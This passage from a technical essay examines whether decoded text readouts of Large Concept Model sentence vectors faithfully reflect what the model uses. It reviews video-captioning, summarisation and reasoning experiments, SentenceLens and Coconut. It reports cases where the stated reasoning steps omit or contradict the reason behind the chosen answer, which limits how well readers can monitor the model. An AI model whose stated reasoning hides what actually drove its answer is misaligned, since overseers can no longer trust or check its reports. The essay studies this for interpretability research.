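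That conclusion seems too strong. The decoder's captions fit the video vectors about as well as human captions do, but neither fits closely. Even adding "not" to a sentence can leave its vector almost unchanged, so a cosine of 0.689 is compatible with many factual errors. When Qiu and colleagues used the captions to search for their source videos, the right video came first for 82.5% of the decoded captions and 87.0% of the human ones. As with the descriptions of activations, this doesn't show that the details are right.

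V-LCM, the LCM that Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned on images and video, made an obvious error in captioning a street scene: "A large building is walking near the corner of a street." The same caption later mentions people walking, so the readout seems to have combined the building with the pedestrians' action, much like the mixed restaurant review. The mistake could have come from the vision encoder, the LCM or the decoder, and the sentence doesn't show which.

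Other errors would be harder to spot. When asked what type of bread appears in a video, the LCM without visual training answered that it was a sandwich slice, while V-LCM answered that it was a bagel. Both are plausible, and a reader would have to watch the video to choose between them, but there is no video to check when an LCM predicts the next sentence of an ordinary document.

### What an LCM uses from a video vector

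Another experiment by Qiu and colleagues comes closest to directly testing whether an LCM uses the information in its readouts. They divided videos of one to five minutes into clips of eight frames and had Meta's 7B LCM, which had not been trained on video, write a summary. In one version, the LCM received the vector of each clip. In the other, they decoded each vector into a caption, encoded the caption with SONAR and gave the LCM the new vector.

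The summaries scored higher on ROUGE-L when the LCM received the original video vectors than when it received re-encoded captions. This held for videos under 90 seconds, between 90 and 150 seconds, and longer. The score fell as the videos got longer with re-encoded captions but stayed stable with the original vectors.

This is the same as swapping a predicted vector for its re-encoded readout, except that here the vectors are part of the model's input. The captions probably left out content that the LCM could use, or added errors that it then repeated, so someone who read only the captions would have had an incomplete or inaccurate account of what the summary was based on. Disruption from unfamiliar vectors can't explain the result, because it would have lowered the scores for the original video vectors.

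The experiment uses an LCM, but the vectors tested may differ more from their readouts than an LCM's own predictions do, because diffusion reduces averaging. The effect could therefore be smaller when an LCM continues from its own sentences. Still, the result shows that an LCM can use information in a vector that is missing from the readout.

### Direct feedback and re-encoding on reasoning tasks

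Hwang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence*, compared the two ways of continuing a document on multi-step reasoning tasks. They adapted GPT-2 to read the question as ordinary tokens and then predict each reasoning step as a vector. Their loss resembles SONAR-LLM's but adds a term that pulls the prediction towards the correct embedding.

The experiments compared three kinds of embedding. A semantic embedding encodes one step on its own, as a SONAR embedding does. For a contextual embedding, the encoder reads the question and all earlier steps, and the decoder produces the next step. An aligned contextual embedding is trained with an extra term that moves it closer to the semantic embedding of that next step.

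The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model continued from its predicted vector ("direct") and when it continued from the decoded text ("re-encoded").

| Method | Logic | Commonsense | Math | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic, re-encoded | 83.6 | 28.5 | 38.9 | 32.9 |
| Semantic, direct | 86.0 | 27.5 | 29.6 | 30.8 |
| Contextual, re-encoded | 91.4 | 35.2 | 39.0 | 70.0 |
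| Contextual, direct | 92.6 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 70.5 |
| Aligned contextual, re-encoded | 79.8 | 40.3 | 37.1 | 76.3 |
| Aligned contextual, direct | 81.6 | 35.5 | 38.3 | 80.8 |
| Written chain of thought | 77.5 | 35.7 | 43.4 | 84.3 |
| Coconut (hidden states) | 97.0 | 34.0 | 34.1 | 37.9 |
| Answer without steps | 76.7 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 36.8 |

The rows for semantic embeddings are the most relevant to Meta's LCM. Direct feedback made little difference on three tasks but lowered the math score by 9.3 points. A hybrid model that read semantic embeddings and predicted contextual ones lost 11.0 points in math. The math test has about 1,300 questions, so these drops are unlikely to be due to chance. Without decoding and re-encoding to remove them, small errors in a vector apparently carried over into later steps.

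A test by Hwang and colleagues supports this. They added random noise to the aligned contextual embeddings for math and commonsense questions. Accuracy fell more slowly with re-encoding than without it, and it fell more on math than on commonsense questions.

Re-encoding made the answer worse in the invented example of the two lorries, but in these math problems it seems to have removed more errors than useful information. In both cases, the difference between a vector and its readout affects later steps.

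The smaller differences in the table are less reliable because the planning and commonsense tests had only 380 and 611 questions, and Hwang and colleagues reported the best test score among several saved versions of each model. They measured only the final answers and didn't change a claim in one step to see whether later steps changed too, so the results don't show which parts of a readout the model used.

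On the logic puzzles, contextual embeddings scored 92.6% with direct feedback, and aligned ones scored 81.6%. Hwang and colleagues suggest that keeping track of several possibilities at once helps a model solve these puzzles, and that pulling each vector towards one sentence makes this harder. If so, the vectors that work best for such puzzles may be the hardest to describe in a single sentence. Re-encoding the unaligned embeddings still gave 91.4%, but their encoder reads the question again and could recover the other possibilities from it. SONAR couldn't do that because it encodes one sentence at a time.

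### Decoding the layers between two steps

Hwang and colleagues also built SentenceLens, which can use their sentence decoder to turn an intermediate layer's hidden state into a readable sentence before the model finishes a step. SONAR's decoder can't do this for the internal layers of Meta's LCM.

The published examples are hard to interpret. In one, the question is why someone would take a bus to work, and the correct option is "commute". Before the model completes the first step, one layer decodes to "A person spends time commuting to work." Hwang and colleagues take this as a sign that the answer can emerge early. But the model has just read "commute" among the options, so the layer might only reflect that input. Running the same question with different options would help distinguish these explanations.

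Another question is, "If you are hungry and going fishing, why would you be going fishing?" The options include having fun and catching fish. The decoded steps describe fishing as an activity for people who enjoy the outdoors, then as something people do for fun, and finally as a recreational activity. The model then chooses catching fish, although the steps support having fun.

A possible explanation comes from SentenceLens, which decodes the hidden states at two layers between the third and fourth steps into a sentence about catching fish as a source of food. The model may have used this reason without stating it in a step, or it may only have associated fishing with catching fish. Replacing those hidden states and checking whether the answer changes would help decide between these explanations, but Hwang and colleagues report no such test.

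GPT-4o rated the decoded steps from 1 to 5 on relevance, fluency, conciseness, soundness and interpretability. Most scores were above 3 but lower than those for written chains of thought, and the gap was largest for soundness. The ratings measure how good the text is as an argument, not whether it matches the model's computation, and a flawed argument might accurately report flawed reasoning.

The encoder, decoder and reasoning model used with SentenceLens all started from the same fine-tuned GPT-2, which may be why intermediate layers decode into sensible sentences. SONAR's decoder and the LCM don't share a starting model. Someone could adapt the SentenceLens method to decode an LCM's partly denoised vectors, but the SentenceLens results would be weak evidence that the decoded text could be trusted.

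### Hidden states and written reasoning

Coconut, a method from 2024, feeds an LLM's last hidden state back in as the next input without writing a token. In a comparison by Hwang and colleagues, it had the highest score in logic (97.0%) but reached only 37.9% in planning, against 84.3% for a written chain of thought. Coconut has no decoder trained on real sentences that can turn its hidden states into text. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (Borazjanizadeh and McClelland, 2025) describes a model that stores one vector per sentence as memory for later tokens, also without decoding it into text. A researcher would have to train a verbalizer to read either model's vectors. An LCM already has a decoder, but this doesn't make the model more likely to use the content of the decoded text.

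A written chain of thought needs no decoder, because the text itself is the model's next input, but it can still leave out what determined the answer. On the fishing question, the model that Hwang and colleagues trained to write out its steps ended with "Seeing the fish is a primary motivation for engaging in fishing." That supports the option "to see the fish", but the model chose catching fish. In the logic test, writing out the steps raised accuracy only from 76.7% to 77.5%, so most of the correct answers probably didn't require them. In planning, it raised accuracy from 36.8% to 84.3%, which suggests the written steps mattered much more. Even when a written chain omits a reason, everything the model carries forward can be recomputed from the question and the text so far. The same would be true of an LCM only if it re-encoded its readouts.
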